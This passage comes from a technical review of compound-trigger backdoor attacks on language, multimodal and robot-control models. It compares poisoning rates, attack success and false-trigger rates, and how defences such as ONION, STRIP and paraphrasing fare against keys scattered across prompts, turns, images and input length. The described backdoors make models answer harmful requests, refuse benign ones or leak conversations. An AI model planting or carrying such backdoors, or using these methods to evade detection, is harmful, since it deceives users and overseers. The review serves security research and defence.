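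Souly and colleagues found no such increase when they trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Using 100 documents did not work at any size. They trained 72 models, three for each configuration. In fine-tuning, which is closer to CBA, they made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

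Huang and colleagues kept the clean data fixed at 16,000 messages, so a higher percentage of poison meant more poisoned samples, and they claim that a larger model needs more of them. Souly and colleagues increased the clean data along with the model size, and the number of poisoned samples needed did not rise. If larger models needed more poisoned samples for the same clean data, the number should have risen in these experiments too, unless something about the larger runs offset the effect.

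Hu and colleagues compared models trained on the same 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, so their comparison is the closer match to the LLaMA series in this respect. The attack succeeded more often in larger models. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts for 13.1% of prompts in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The success rates for single attempts were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%. The models were tested after further training on clean data, so these rates reflect both how well each model learned the backdoor and how well the backdoor survived.

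Souly and colleagues had left open whether harder behaviours need more data than the 250 documents that sufficed for a simple backdoor. For this more complicated behaviour, Hu and colleagues got no successes with 250 documents in any of the three model sizes. Even with 50,000 documents, a rare-string trigger succeeded only 0.6% of the time in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. The larger models were also trained on more clean text, and each result comes from a single run. The results show that it is unsafe to extrapolate from a simple backdoor.

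Most of the recent evidence therefore contradicts the claim that larger models need more poison, but none of these newer experiments used two keys with negative samples. A compound trigger is harder to learn and may need more examples than a single-key trigger at any model size. Training each size of LLaMA several times at poisoning rates of 1%, 3% and 5% would show whether size has any effect on CBA.

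### The composite attack in BackdoorLLM

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, includes a version of the composite attack on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models. Most of these are newer than the models in the original experiments, though all are now much less capable than current ones. The table shows how often each backdoored model produced the attacker's output when the prompt contained all the keys and, in brackets, when it contained none.

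| Model | Wrong sentiment label | Insulting answer | Refusal of a harmless request | Answer to a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.94% (60.11%) | 63.33% (0.11%) | 82.16% (0.50%) | 84.85% (27.27%) |
| Llama-2-13B | 96.43% (60.92%) | 88.71% (2.11%) | 82.15% (0.00%) | 85.51% (9.29%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.00% (58.12%) | 91.30% (5.21%) | 89.63% (0.33%) | 87.87% (31.82%) |
| Mistral-7B | 100.00% (48.48%) | 80.22% (1.00%) | 87.78% (0.40%) | 93.62% (51.06%) |

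The columns for insults and refusals are the easiest to interpret, because the models almost never produce these outputs without the keys. The results in the last column, for harmful requests, have to be compared with those of the unaltered model. Mistral-7B answered about 83% of the harmful requests that contained a trigger before it was backdoored, so its 93.62% is a gain of only about ten percentage points. Llama-2-13B rose much more, from about 16% to 85.51%. The tests are small, with 200 requests for refusals and insults and 120 for harmful requests, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

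These figures don't show that the backdoors need all their keys. *BackdoorLLM* puts three keys into one instruction, so it lacks the defining feature of CBA, which is that the keys are in separate parts of the prompt. As described, the training data contain prompts with all three keys and prompts with none (400 of each for the harmful requests), but no negative samples with one or two. The tests also used either the full trigger or no trigger, so the rates in brackets are not FTRs.

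LLaMA-7B trained this way, without negative samples, responded to one of its two keys nearly every time at most poisoning rates. The backdoors in *BackdoorLLM* may well do the same. Checking would take little work, because the benchmark also contains an "any key" attack that uses the same three keys one at a time. Running that attack's test prompts through the models with the composite backdoor would give the missing rates for single keys. Only the three pairs of keys would need new prompts.

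## Keys in images, conversation turns, prompt length and robot inputs

A compound trigger can combine keys of different kinds, such as a word and an image patch, or a word and the length of the prompt. Models process these inputs in different ways, so one key is usually much easier to detect, and the model tends to respond to that key alone. Negative samples can correct this, but only if the model can detect the harder key.

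Separate channels also simplify training for the attacker. A word key can't end up in the image, or a patch in the question, so the attacker doesn't have to train against misplaced keys. With two keys, that leaves two incomplete triggers to train against instead of seven.

### A word in the question and a patch in the image

In visual question answering, a model gives a short answer to a question about an image. Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, planted backdoors that needed both a particular word at the start of the question and a small square patch in the middle of the image. When both were present, the model was supposed to give the same answer to every question.

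The attacker in this study supplies the finished model but can't change its object detector, which a trusted third party has already trained. The detector converts each image into numerical descriptions of 36 regions, and the rest of the model receives only those descriptions. Nobody trained the detector to notice the patch, so its descriptions may distort the patch or leave it out.

Walmer and colleagues altered 1% of the 443,757 training questions and divided the altered questions into three equal parts of about 1,480 each. The first part contained both keys and the attacker's answer. The second contained only the word and the third only the patch, both with correct answers. The 1% includes these negative samples, while the rates in Huang and colleagues' work exclude them.

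For each setting, they trained eight models from different random starting weights and averaged the results. They counted an attack as successful only if none of the ten people who had answered the question gave the attacker's answer, which avoids the inflation that affects some other success rates.

They first tried patches in five plain colours. The best average success rate was 80.1%, but the question word alone activated the backdoor on almost 30% of questions, while the patch alone did so less than 0.3% of the time. The next table compares one of the better plain patches with the best patch they designed for the detector.

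| Image key | Training data altered | Both keys | Question word alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 0.1% | 66.7% | 45.1% |
| Plain patch | 1% | 78.5% | 22.7% |
| Optimised patch | 0.1% | 91.1% | 1.3% |
| Optimised patch | 1% | 98.3% | 1.1% |

With the plain patch at 1%, the models missed 21.5% of complete triggers and activated wrongly on 22.7% of questions with the word alone. These nearly equal error rates are what one would expect if the models always detected the word but correctly identified whether the patch was present only about 78% of the time.

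The training data also help explain why the backdoor activates too often, rather than too rarely, in a model that can't detect the patch. Half of the altered questions containing the word were paired with the attacker's answer, and the other half with many different correct answers. If a model can't distinguish the two halves, the attacker's answer is usually its best single guess.

### Designing a patch for the detector

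To strengthen the weaker key, Walmer and colleagues kept the detector fixed and changed the patch's pixels until the detector consistently reported a chosen object with a chosen attribute, such as a colour, wherever the patch appeared. This gave the rest of the model a clear signal to learn from. The best of five such patches gave the 98.3% and 1.1% in the table. The other four succeeded at least 89% of the time on average, and the word alone activated their backdoors at most 11% of the time.

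The researchers also cut patches out of photographs of the same kinds of object. These did very poorly, often worse than a plain colour, so the detector had to respond to a patch strongly and consistently, and showing something it had learned to recognise was not enough.

The backdoors had almost no effect on clean accuracy. The loss was virtually zero at 1%, and at 10% it was 0.21 percentage points with the plain patch and 0.12 with the optimised one.

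At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attackers altered about 440 questions, of which about 150 contained both keys, and the optimised patch still gave 91.1% success. A contributor might be able to slip that many examples, including the negative samples, into a dataset, but would have to know which detector the developer was going to use, because the patch was designed for a particular one.

### 240 models compared

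Walmer and colleagues then varied the architecture. They made 24 poisoned datasets, half with plain patches and half with optimised ones, and trained ten kinds of question-answering model on each. They divided the datasets evenly among four detectors. For comparison, they trained models with just one key. The table gives average success rates.

| Trigger | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Question word only | 100.0% |
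| Plain patch only | 58.6% |
| Optimised patch only | 89.0% |
| Word and plain patch | 77.2% |
| Word and optimised patch | 91.8% |

The plain patch succeeded more often with the word than without it. A backdoor that needed the patch should not succeed much more often than the patch does alone, so many of the extra successes probably came from models that reacted to the word without detecting the patch. A high success rate can therefore be a sign that a backdoor isn't fully compound.

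The researchers conclude that more complex models are more vulnerable. Their main example compares the smallest question-answering model, with 23 million parameters, and one of the largest, with 210 million, both using the simplest detector. The larger model was better at its ordinary task, with 65.5% accuracy against 60.7%. The backdoor succeeded about equally often in both, at 88.6% and 88.0%. The larger model had learned the trigger condition more exactly, since the word alone activated its backdoor 7.2% of the time, against 12.2% in the smaller model. Only three datasets combined this detector with optimised patches, so each of these averages probably covers three models.

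The attack worked better with more complex detectors, except for the largest, where it became less effective, especially with plain patches. The largest detector has only slightly more parameters than the next largest, so some other feature of its design probably made the patches harder to detect. In every combination, the backdoored models were about as accurate on ordinary questions as clean ones, and the weights of their final layers looked much the same.

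### Images and text in larger language models

Huang and colleagues extended their composite attack to versions of LLaMA-7B and LLaMA2-13B that accept images. The image key was a plain red square in the centre of the image, and the text key was a common word anywhere in the instruction. They used 80,000 training examples from the same question-answering data as Walmer and colleagues and 80,000 from LLaVA, a set of conversations about images. The attacker wanted a fixed answer on the question-answering data and a fixed sentence added to the end of the reply on LLaVA.

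With 10% positive samples (8,000 positive and 16,000 negative), every model had a success rate above 92% and false triggered rates below 10%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by less than 1.2 percentage points. For LLaVA, however, the researchers measured accuracy with MMLU, a set of written questions, so the result can't show whether the models became worse at describing images.

The text key again caused nearly all the false activations. The image key alone had a false activation rate close to zero throughout, while the text key alone exceeded 60% in some settings. Using more altered data reduced false activations. In LLaMA-7B on the question-answering data, raising the share of positive samples from 1% to 5% lowered the text key's false activation rate from 21.88% to 6.00% and raised the success rate from 88.97% to 95.70%.

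The text key seems to dominate when the image-processing part of the model does not register the patch clearly. Huang and colleagues suggest instead that it dominates because a word has meaning for a language model and a red square does not, but the patches that Walmer and colleagues cut from photographs showed real objects and often did worse than plain squares. The BackdoorVLM experiments also fit the first explanation, because negative samples largely stopped the text key from working alone when the image key was an optimised patch, but not when it was simple noise.

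### Keys in separate turns of a conversation

A chat model receives the earlier messages again each time it replies, so an attacker can split a trigger into two text keys and put them in different turns.

In *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, Hao, Yang and Lin (2024) used topics as keys. In one version, the user asks harmful questions about two different topics, and the model refuses the first but answers the second. In the other, a harmless question about banking comes before a harmful one about robbery. In both, the model is meant to refuse a harmful question if the other topic has not come up. The training data included 2,000 conversations with both topics, along with safe replies to single-topic questions, refusals of other harmful requests and ordinary helpful conversations. Chen and colleagues class this attack as "triggerless" because its keys are topics rather than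 fixed words, though it still requires both to come up.

The researchers tested TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and Vicuna-7B. The table shows how often each model gave the harmful answer.

| Model and topics | Both topics, clean model | Both topics, backdoored | One topic, clean model | One topic, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, two harmful | 18% | 76% | 5% | 8% |
| TinyLlama, harmless and harmful | 8% | 86% | 5% | 12% |
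| Vicuna-7B, two harmful | 12% | 94% | 6% | 4% |
| Vicuna-7B, harmless and harmful | 3% | 93% | 6% | 4% |

Each rate comes from 100 test conversations, so the differences for a single topic could be due to chance, except possibly TinyLlama's rise from 5% to 12%. Requiring a second topic did not clearly lower the success rate, since a TinyLlama backdoor with one harmful topic succeeded 78% of the time. GPT-4 scored the quality of ordinary replies out of ten. TinyLlama's score changed from 7.57 to 7.63 and 7.13, and Vicuna's from 8.96 to 8.68 and 8.89.

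These tests don't show whether the model had learned the particular pair of topics. It could have learned to answer the second harmful question in a conversation, whatever the topics. To rule this out, a tester would need conversations in which an unrelated topic replaces one of the two.

Hao and colleagues also tested two models from the Alpaca family with both topics in a single message. The attack succeeded 80% and 81% of the time, but the models' refusal rates for other harmful requests fell from 65% to 54% and from 75% to 63%. The largest drop in the chat models was five percentage points. The single-message experiments used only 300 examples of each kind, so the smaller training set may explain the larger drop.

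Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, used words and short strings as keys, one in each of the first two user messages. The attacker wanted the model to refuse a harmless request. The training data included negative samples with one key. In Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded between 79% and 99.7% of the time, and one key alone caused refusals at most 11% of the time. Results for Llama-3-8B were much less consistent and are shown here as the share of conversations in which the model refused.

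| Keys | Poisoning rate | Both keys | First key alone | Second key alone | No keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare strings | 5% | 75.0% | 38.3% | 37.8% | 35.5% |
| Rare strings | 10% | 89.0% | 30.6% | 59.8% | 13.7% |
| Rare strings | 20% | 99.7% | 16.7% | 8.2% | 3.9% |
| Names | 5% | 62.9% | 11.9% | 36.6% | 8.4% |
| Names | 10% | 72.2% | 28.9% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Names | 20% | 89.7% | 42.1% | 9.4% | 6.6% |
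| Optimised strings | 5% | 64.8% | 44.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Optimised strings | 10% | 85.2% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Optimised strings | 20% | 83.2% | 9.2% | 21.5% | 1.6% |

The first key caused more false refusals in five rows and the second in four. When the keys were an image and a word, the word was nearly always the cause. Here both keys are text of the same type, and which one causes more false refusals seems to depend on chance in training.

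The last column is needed to interpret the others. In the first row, each key alone led to refusals about 38% of the time, but the model already refused far too often, turning down 35.5% of conversations with no keys, so the keys added almost nothing. In the second row, by contrast, the second key added 46 percentage points.

Under Lian and colleagues' thresholds of 80% and 20%, only two of the nine Llama-3 backdoors would count as compound, compared with eight of the nine in Mistral. Model size is not a convincing explanation for this difference, because Llama-3 has eight billion parameters and Mistral has seven billion, although Tong and colleagues think that smaller models learn backdoors more easily.

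The paper's "clean accuracy" is the share of ordinary conversations in which the model did not give the attacker's refusal, so it doesn't measure answer quality.

Tong and colleagues also rearranged the keys when testing Mistral-7B. Swapping the two keys made little difference in most cases, so the model had not learned their order. Moving the second key from the second message to the third lowered the average success rate from 94% to 54%. The researchers attribute this drop to the model forgetting earlier context. But the keys had always been in the first two messages during training, so the model may have learned to respond to them mainly in those positions.

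In one test, they put the first key in both messages and left out the second. With names as keys, the backdoor activated less than 0.3% of the time. With optimised strings at a 5% poisoning rate, it activated 75.6% of the time, although neither string on its own had activated it in more than 1% of conversations. That model had apparently learned to react to a strange string in each of two messages, rather than to the two specific strings. It would pass a test that used each key once, but its backdoor isn't compound, because repeating a single key can activate it.

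A key can also come from the model's own earlier answers, which become part of its input at the next turn. Zhang and colleagues put the trigger there, so the user doesn't have to type it.

### Prompt length and turn number

A key can be a property of the message other than its content, such as its length. Language models receive information about the position of each token, which they need to tell one word order from another. *MetaBackdoor* (May 2026) uses this information to make input length a trigger.

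Length works well as the only key. In Gemma-3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, inputs that met a minimum length activated the backdoor 99.49% of the time in a news-classification task. To find out why, the researchers took short inputs and changed only the position numbers. Adding the same amount to every number had no effect, and the model gave the target label 24.2% of the time, about as often as that label is correct. Doubling the distance between positions raised this to 81.7%, and tripling the distance raised it to 100%. The model was therefore reacting to the apparent distance between tokens rather than the number of tokens.

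A length threshold is a less exact trigger than a word, which is either present or absent. One backdoor was supposed to reveal the model's hidden instructions once the input reached 64 tokens. It did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens, 55% at 63, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67. The false triggered rate for a length key therefore depends on which lengths the tester chooses, and testing only very short inputs would make the backdoor look more precise than it is.

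The two-key version also requires a special token at the start of the input. The training set had 3,000 ordinary examples, 300 positive samples and 300 negative samples for each single key. Even with these negative samples, the token began to activate the backdoor in inputs that were too short. The researchers call this "feature dominance" and corrected it by using more negative samples with lengths close to the threshold, where the model made its mistakes. After that, the backdoor's activation rate below the threshold stayed near the clean model's rate, even with the token present, and the backdoor activated reliably above the threshold.

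*MetaBackdoor* presents the two-key result as activation curves, without an overall success rate or clean accuracy. Its length-only experiments give some idea of the likely losses in both. Extra training near the threshold sharpened the boundary but lowered the highest success rate. An exact-length trigger lowered clean accuracy on news classification by less than one percentage point, but a length trigger lowered the MMLU score by about 5.6 points.

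Length also differs from a word because users supply it without meaning to. In another length-only test, the backdoor triggered an attempt to send the conversation to an outsider in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 78.1% of longer ones. Once a conversation is long enough, a trigger that combines a word with a minimum length effectively needs only the word.

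The same is true of a trigger that counts turns. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who tampers with the code that calculates the training error but leaves the stored training data unchanged. Their main backdoor replaces every reply from the ninth turn onwards with a fixed response. Across four models, it succeeded on 98.10% of those turns and activated on 0.04% of earlier ones. A two-key variant also requires a particular string in the user's message, so a tester who tried that string only in short conversations would see nothing unusual.

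The turn-number backdoor affected ordinary use more than MMLU scores suggest. MMLU accuracy changed by between −1.1 and +2.3 percentage points, but on MT-Bench, LLaMA-2's score fell by 0.41 points out of ten and Qwen3's by 0.95, or about 12%. MT-Bench conversations have only two turns, so the backdoor can't have activated in them, and the models' ordinary replies must have become worse.

### A robot's arm position, camera image and instruction

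Syeda and Elmahallawy (November 2026) combined three keys in one trigger: a changed reading of the robot arm's joint positions, a noise pattern in the camera images and an activating word at the end of the instruction. They planted the backdoor in SmolVLA, a robot-control model with 450 million parameters, using recorded demonstrations of sorting cubes and moving a toy brick into a box.

They altered 20% of the demonstrations. In half of these, they replaced the activating word with a restoring word and kept the robot's correct actions. In the other half, 75% of the frames had the full trigger and the attacker's action, and the remaining 25% were divided among the six incomplete combinations. If all demonstrations are equally long, the full trigger appears in 7.5% of all frames and each incomplete combination in about 0.4%.

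The full trigger succeeded in 71% of test frames for cube sorting and 63% for the brick task. None of the six incomplete combinations activated the backdoor in either task. This is the clearest separation in any mixed-channel study, but it should be treated with caution. Each test used 100 frames, so a true activation rate of up to about 3% could have produced no activations. To test the image key alone, the researchers applied only half of the noise pattern. When they used an undivided, full-strength pattern in a related two-key backdoor, the image alone activated it 12% of the time. The paper also says that the incomplete training samples left out the activating word, although three of the six combinations are supposed to include it, so it is unclear how well the tests cover the instruction key.

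The success rate also depends on the threshold for counting a success. A robot's action is a set of numbers, and the researchers counted a success when the first predicted action was within 1.5 standard deviations of the attacker's. For a two-key backdoor whose keys are the arm position and the activating word, success on cube sorting would be 44% with a threshold of one standard deviation and 83% with a threshold of two.

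That two-key backdoor succeeded 67% and 66% of the time on the two tasks, so adding the image key did not consistently lower the success rate. A small drop would be hard to detect, because the three-key success rate on cube sorting rose and fell as the share of altered demonstrations grew. It was 41% with 15% of demonstrations altered, 71% with 20%, 53% with 25% and 70% with 30%.

The model had partly learned the format of the instruction key instead of the word itself. In the two-key version, paraphrases of the activating word never activated the backdoor, but another word in the same kind of brackets, which had not been in the training data, activated it 48% of the time.

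Syeda and Elmahallawy report perfect clean performance, meaning that no ordinary frame produced the attacker's action. The robot model with the three-key backdoor completed 90% of ordinary cube-sorting episodes and 83% of ordinary brick episodes. They compare these figures only with those of other backdoored models, not a clean one. The closest substitute for a clean model is one in which a rival attack failed completely, which completed 85% and 89% respectively. The backdoor therefore had no clear effect on ordinary tasks, though a loss of a few points is possible.

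In OpenVLA, a larger model with seven billion parameters, the three-key trigger succeeded only 24% to 50% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. OpenVLA doesn't take joint positions as a separate input, so the researchers wrote them into the prompt, which left two channels instead of three. They also filmed a real robot arm acting out the attack, but it followed scripted movements and was not controlled by a backdoored model.

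## Whether checking inputs reveals the keys

An operator can check each prompt for backdoor triggers before the model answers it, for example by looking for odd words, rewording the text or watching how the model reacts. Attackers scatter keys over a prompt partly to get past such checks, but a trigger that needs every key fails if a check removes any of them.

### How conspicuous scattered keys are

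Huang and colleagues use two measures of how much the keys disturb a text. Let $x$ be the original text and $x'$ the same text with keys added. The embedding change compares the two texts' embeddings, $e(x)$ and $e(x')$, which are lists of numbers that represent their content:

$$\Delta_e = 1-\cos\big(e(x),\,e(x')\big)$$

It is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. The perplexity change is the rise in perplexity that the keys cause:

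$$\Delta_p=\text{PPL}(x')-\text{PPL}(x)$$

The researchers compared CBA, which puts one key in the instruction and one in the input, with attacks that put both keys in the same part. For this comparison, they placed every key at the end of its part. The table shows the rise in perplexity when a checker reads one part at a time.

| Dataset | Part checked | One key there (CBA) | Both keys there |
|---|---|---|---|
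| Twitter | instruction | 374 | 783 |
| Twitter | input | 54 | 115 |
| Emotion | instruction | 505 | 1,601 |
| Emotion | input | 572 | 1,294 |
| Alpaca | instruction | 127 | 257 |
| Alpaca | input | 795 | 4,567 |

Scattering the keys gives a smaller rise in every row and a smaller embedding change, for example 0.013 compared with 0.030 for the Emotion instruction. This is unsurprising, since adding one word to a text disturbs it less than adding two.

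Scattering two keys across two parts gives the checker two altered parts to find, while putting both keys in one part gives it only one. Suppose a check catches a part with one key 10% of the time, independently for each part. It then catches 19% of scattered triggers, so scattering helps the attacker only if the check would catch a part with both keys more than 19% of the time. Huang and colleagues don't report detection rates for this comparison.

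The advantage disappears when the checker reads the whole prompt at once. The next table gives the rise in perplexity in that case.

| Dataset | Scattered keys (CBA) | Both in the instruction | Both in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 27.0 | 25.0 | 24.1 |
| Emotion | 27.0 | 30.5 | 22.3 |
| Alpaca | 19.6 | 31.7 | 10.3 |

All three arrangements change the embedding by 0.000795 on Emotion and by 0.000488 on Twitter. An embedding that averaged over the words and ignored their order would give this result. On Alpaca, the change is about 0.004 for scattered keys and 0.001 for two keys in the instruction, so scattering makes the trigger more conspicuous there, possibly because many Alpaca prompts have an empty input and a key in that part adds text where there was none.

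Huang and colleagues argue that scattering is still the better choice because an attacker usually doesn't know how the operator checks prompts. Their argument is reasonable, since scattering helps the attacker against one kind of check and usually does little harm against the other, although an operator can run both.

The rises in perplexity aren't enough to tell whether any of these prompts would stand out in practice, because a checker would also need to know how much ordinary prompts vary. Short texts tend to have higher and more variable perplexity even without keys, so a rise of 505 isn't necessarily easier to detect than one of 27. For Emotion and Twitter, the instruction is always the same sentence, so an operator who wrote it can find an extra word more simply, by comparing each prompt with the stored original.

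### Deleting words that look out of place

ONION works like the filter that Yang and colleagues used on the SOS attack. *MSDT* (2022) gives its score for the $i$-th word of a text as

$$f_i=p_0-p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ is the perplexity without that word. A high score means that the text becomes more predictable when the word is gone. ONION deletes words whose scores pass a threshold.

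Huang and colleagues tested ONION on prompts in which the instruction key was the second word of the instruction and the input key was the first word of the input. ONION removed none of the instruction keys and 12.10% of the input keys. Since the trigger needs both, about 12% of the triggers would have been incomplete after filtering. They don't report the threshold, how many ordinary words ONION deleted, or the success rate after filtering.

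The paper attributes ONION's failure to the very low perplexity changes in its concealment test. But perplexity in that test rose by 54 to 795 for single parts, and the keys were in different positions.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) later got a very different result in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, which compares CBA with an attack of their own that is triggered by the emotional style of a message. They inserted the CBA keys at random positions and set ONION's threshold to flag about 5% of clean prompts. The table shows their results for CBA in Llama 2 with 1% of the training data poisoned.

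| Dataset | ASR without ONION | ASR with ONION | Triggered prompts flagged | Clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News (news topics) | 96.70% | 25.75% | 50.52% | 5.30% |
| TREC (question types) | 97.60% | 48.80% | 52.40% | 5.80% |
| Alpaca | 89.95% | 11.67% | 9.67% | 4.40% |

The filtering cost little accuracy on AG's News (95.55% before and 95.40% after) and more on TREC (97.20% and 93.40%).

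The position of the keys could explain much of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues show that even a common word stands out if it splits a familiar phrase, as randomly inserted words often do. An adverb at the start of a message doesn't split a phrase, and an attacker who writes the prompt can choose that natural position. The result from Huang and colleagues is therefore closer to what a careful attacker would achieve. If the attacker relies on software to insert the keys, or on other people to type them, the later result may be the better guide.

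Some of the later figures are inconsistent. On Alpaca, ONION flagged fewer than 10% of triggered prompts, yet filtering stopped 87% of the attacks that had succeeded. Deleting words from so few prompts could not stop that many attacks, so the two measurements probably used different rules. The differences between models are also odd, because ONION uses only the text and at the same threshold deletes the same words for every model. On TREC, the filtered prompts still activated the backdoor 50.20% of the time in Vicuna but only 1.60% of the time in Mistral. Mistral's backdoor may have depended on something besides the two keys. Liu and colleagues don't measure false triggered rates, so it is unclear whether their versions of CBA needed both keys.

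Neither group is neutral, because researchers who propose an attack want defences to fail against it, and those who propose a rival want the older attack to look weak. A test by an attack's designers can show that a defence misses one version of the attack at one setting, but not that it would still fail if tuned for that attack, because the designers have little reason to look for the best settings. The two tests of ONION against CBA mainly give a range for the defence's effect, from hardly any to stopping most attacks that would otherwise succeed.

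Liu and colleagues also tested CUBE, which checks the training data instead of the prompts. It groups similar training examples and flags suspicious groups. On TREC, it found 16.36% of the CBA samples (9 of 55) and wrongly flagged 2.09% of the clean ones. It found none of the samples from four other attacks, including the emotional one. Only a developer who has the training data can use CUBE, so it doesn't protect against a dishonest model supplier.

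### Deleting the words that the model relies on

A common word can look normal and still decide the model's answer. IMBERT, which He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMBERT*, designed for BERT classifiers, looks for words with that kind of influence. One version treats the model's own prediction $\hat y$ as the correct answer, calculates the error $L$ and measures how sensitive that error is to each word's embedding $x_i$:

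$$g_i=\left\lVert \frac{\partial L(\hat y)}{\partial x_i}\right\rVert_2$$

The other version measures how much attention each word receives from the rest of the text in the model's last layer. Both versions delete or mask the words with the highest scores.

The sensitivity version identified 98.5% of the rare words inserted into short film-review sentences, compared with 56.7% for the attention version. Deleting the three highest-scoring words also removed many words needed for correct classification. The sensitivity version cut the attack success rate from 100% to 36.7% but lowered clean accuracy by 16.6 percentage points. A more cautious version lowered clean accuracy by only 1.0 point, but the attack still succeeded 60.4% of the time.

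Huang and colleagues tested only the attention version. On Emotion, with 10% positive samples, CBA still succeeded more than 95% of the time in every model. They suggest that the link between an input word and the answer is less direct in models trained to predict the next word than in ordinary classifiers. That may be right, but the attention version was also weaker at finding single words in BERT, so the test doesn't show whether the sensitivity version would have found the keys.

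A compound trigger may be easier to find by its effect on the answer than by how it looks. If a backdoor needs every key, deleting any one of them changes the answer, so a check that deletes one word at a time would find at least two decisive words in a two-key prompt. The check would miss an OR trigger with both words present, because either word is enough on its own. But ordinary sentences contain decisive words too. He et al. give the example of a review that calls a film "tedious", which the classifier can't label correctly without that word. A defender would have to find out how often deleting a single word changes the answer to an ordinary prompt.

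### Testing whether the answer is too stable

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), designed for image classifiers, takes the opposite approach and checks whether the answer stays the same when most of the input changes. It blends the incoming image with many other images and records the model's prediction for each blend. The predictions for a normal image vary, but if the image contains a trigger that works on any background, the model keeps giving the attacker's label. STRIP therefore flags an image when the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their variation, is too low. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered images.

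Huang and colleagues adapted STRIP to detect CBA in a LLaMA-7B model that answers questions about images. They blended each image with 100 clean ones, left the question unchanged and recorded the share of blends that produced the most common answer. On 100 triggered and 100 clean inputs, STRIP caught fewer than 30% of the triggered ones while wrongly flagging 10% of the clean ones.

The researchers think the question asked with the image explains this. A model asked about the weather in a picture may keep its original answer even when the blended image shows no weather. Clean inputs then look as stable as triggered ones. The same problem would affect a one-key backdoor, and the researchers didn't test one for comparison, so the result doesn't show that a second key makes STRIP less effective.

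In general, though, extra keys should make this check less effective, because STRIP works only if the trigger survives the changes. If each key survives a change half the time, independently of the others, the attacker's answer appears in about half of the altered copies of a one-key prompt but only about a quarter of the copies of a two-key prompt. The two-key prompt therefore looks more like a normal one.

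### Losing one key is enough

The same weakness helps a defender who rewrites prompts to break the trigger. Suppose that rewriting leaves each of $n$ keys intact with probability $s$, independently of the others. The success rate after rewriting is then roughly

$$s^n\cdot\text{ASR}+(1-s^n)\cdot\text{FTR}$$

The first term covers prompts that keep every key, and the second covers prompts that lose at least one. If $s$ is 0.5, the full trigger survives half the time with one key, a quarter with two and an eighth with three.

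Because of the second term, a backdoor is fragile only if its FTR is low. In LLaMA-7B trained without negative samples, the input key alone activated the backdoor almost every time, so its two-key trigger would survive rewriting about as often as a one-key trigger. Negative samples prevent this accidental activation, but they also stop the backdoor from working when rewriting removes one of the keys.

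The keys may not survive independently. A rewriter that changes some prompts heavily and others hardly at all tends to keep or lose both keys together, so with $s$ at 0.5 the chance that both survive would be between 25% and 50%. The attacker can also try again. Five independent attempts succeed at least once 76% of the time if each has a 25% chance, and 97% of the time if each has a 50% chance.

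*Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) provides some early evidence. It tested ways of altering messages to defend against the SOS attack, whose trigger requires several common words. The table shows results on 5,000 comments from the Jigsaw toxicity data. The four word-level methods altered 30% of the words, leaving punctuation and very common function words unchanged.

| Change to the message | ASR | Clean accuracy | Running time |
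|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.18% | 82.44% | – |
| Synonyms | 26.95% | 80.23% | 0.3 min |
| Synonyms with the same part of speech | 22.68% | 81.54% | 25 min |
| Words predicted by BERT | 34.76% | 81.19% | 37 min |
| One letter deleted from each word | 34.05% | 80.35% | 0.1 min |
| Translation into German and back | 43.43% | 79.88% | 142 min |
| ONION | 67.76% | 68.91% | 32 min |

Every rewriting method weakened the attack more than ONION did and reduced accuracy much less. Altering more words lowered the attack's success rate to as little as 10%. Translation worked less well than the word-level changes, probably because it often rearranges a sentence but keeps its main words.

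If each key had a 70% chance of survival, a three-key trigger would survive 34.3% of the time, close to the measured 34.05% and 34.76%. This match is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper doesn't give the number of keys, although Yang and colleagues mainly used three. In their tests on Jigsaw, incomplete triggers also gave the target label about 10% of the time, which would raise the prediction to about 41%. The description also doesn't make clear whether the 30% refers to all words or only to those the method could change. If it refers to all words, the keys changed more often, and a trigger with fewer keys could give the same result. The study didn't test a one-key backdoor, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the extra keys.

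ONION lowered SOS's attack success rate from 99.18% to 67.76%, which also looks surprising because Yang and colleagues' filter found almost none of the SOS triggers on the same data. Placement may again be the reason, since Yang and colleagues put the keys in a natural sentence, while the 2022 paper describes them as words inserted at random positions. The 2022 paper's ONION baseline was also limited because the researchers could not calculate a perplexity for the comments that were not in English.

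*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports more recent tests of paraphrasing, on models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Without a defence, backdoors in three code models succeeded about 89% of the time. After a language model paraphrased the requests, the average success rate fell to 23.93% on one set of test problems. The paraphraser sometimes kept the trigger words or replaced them with synonyms that still worked. On a second set of problems, one attack still succeeded 60.71% of the time in Qwen2.5-Coder, but only 14.29% of the time in CodeLlama. The paper doesn't present these triggers as compound, so it seems paraphrasing can often stop simpler triggers from working too.

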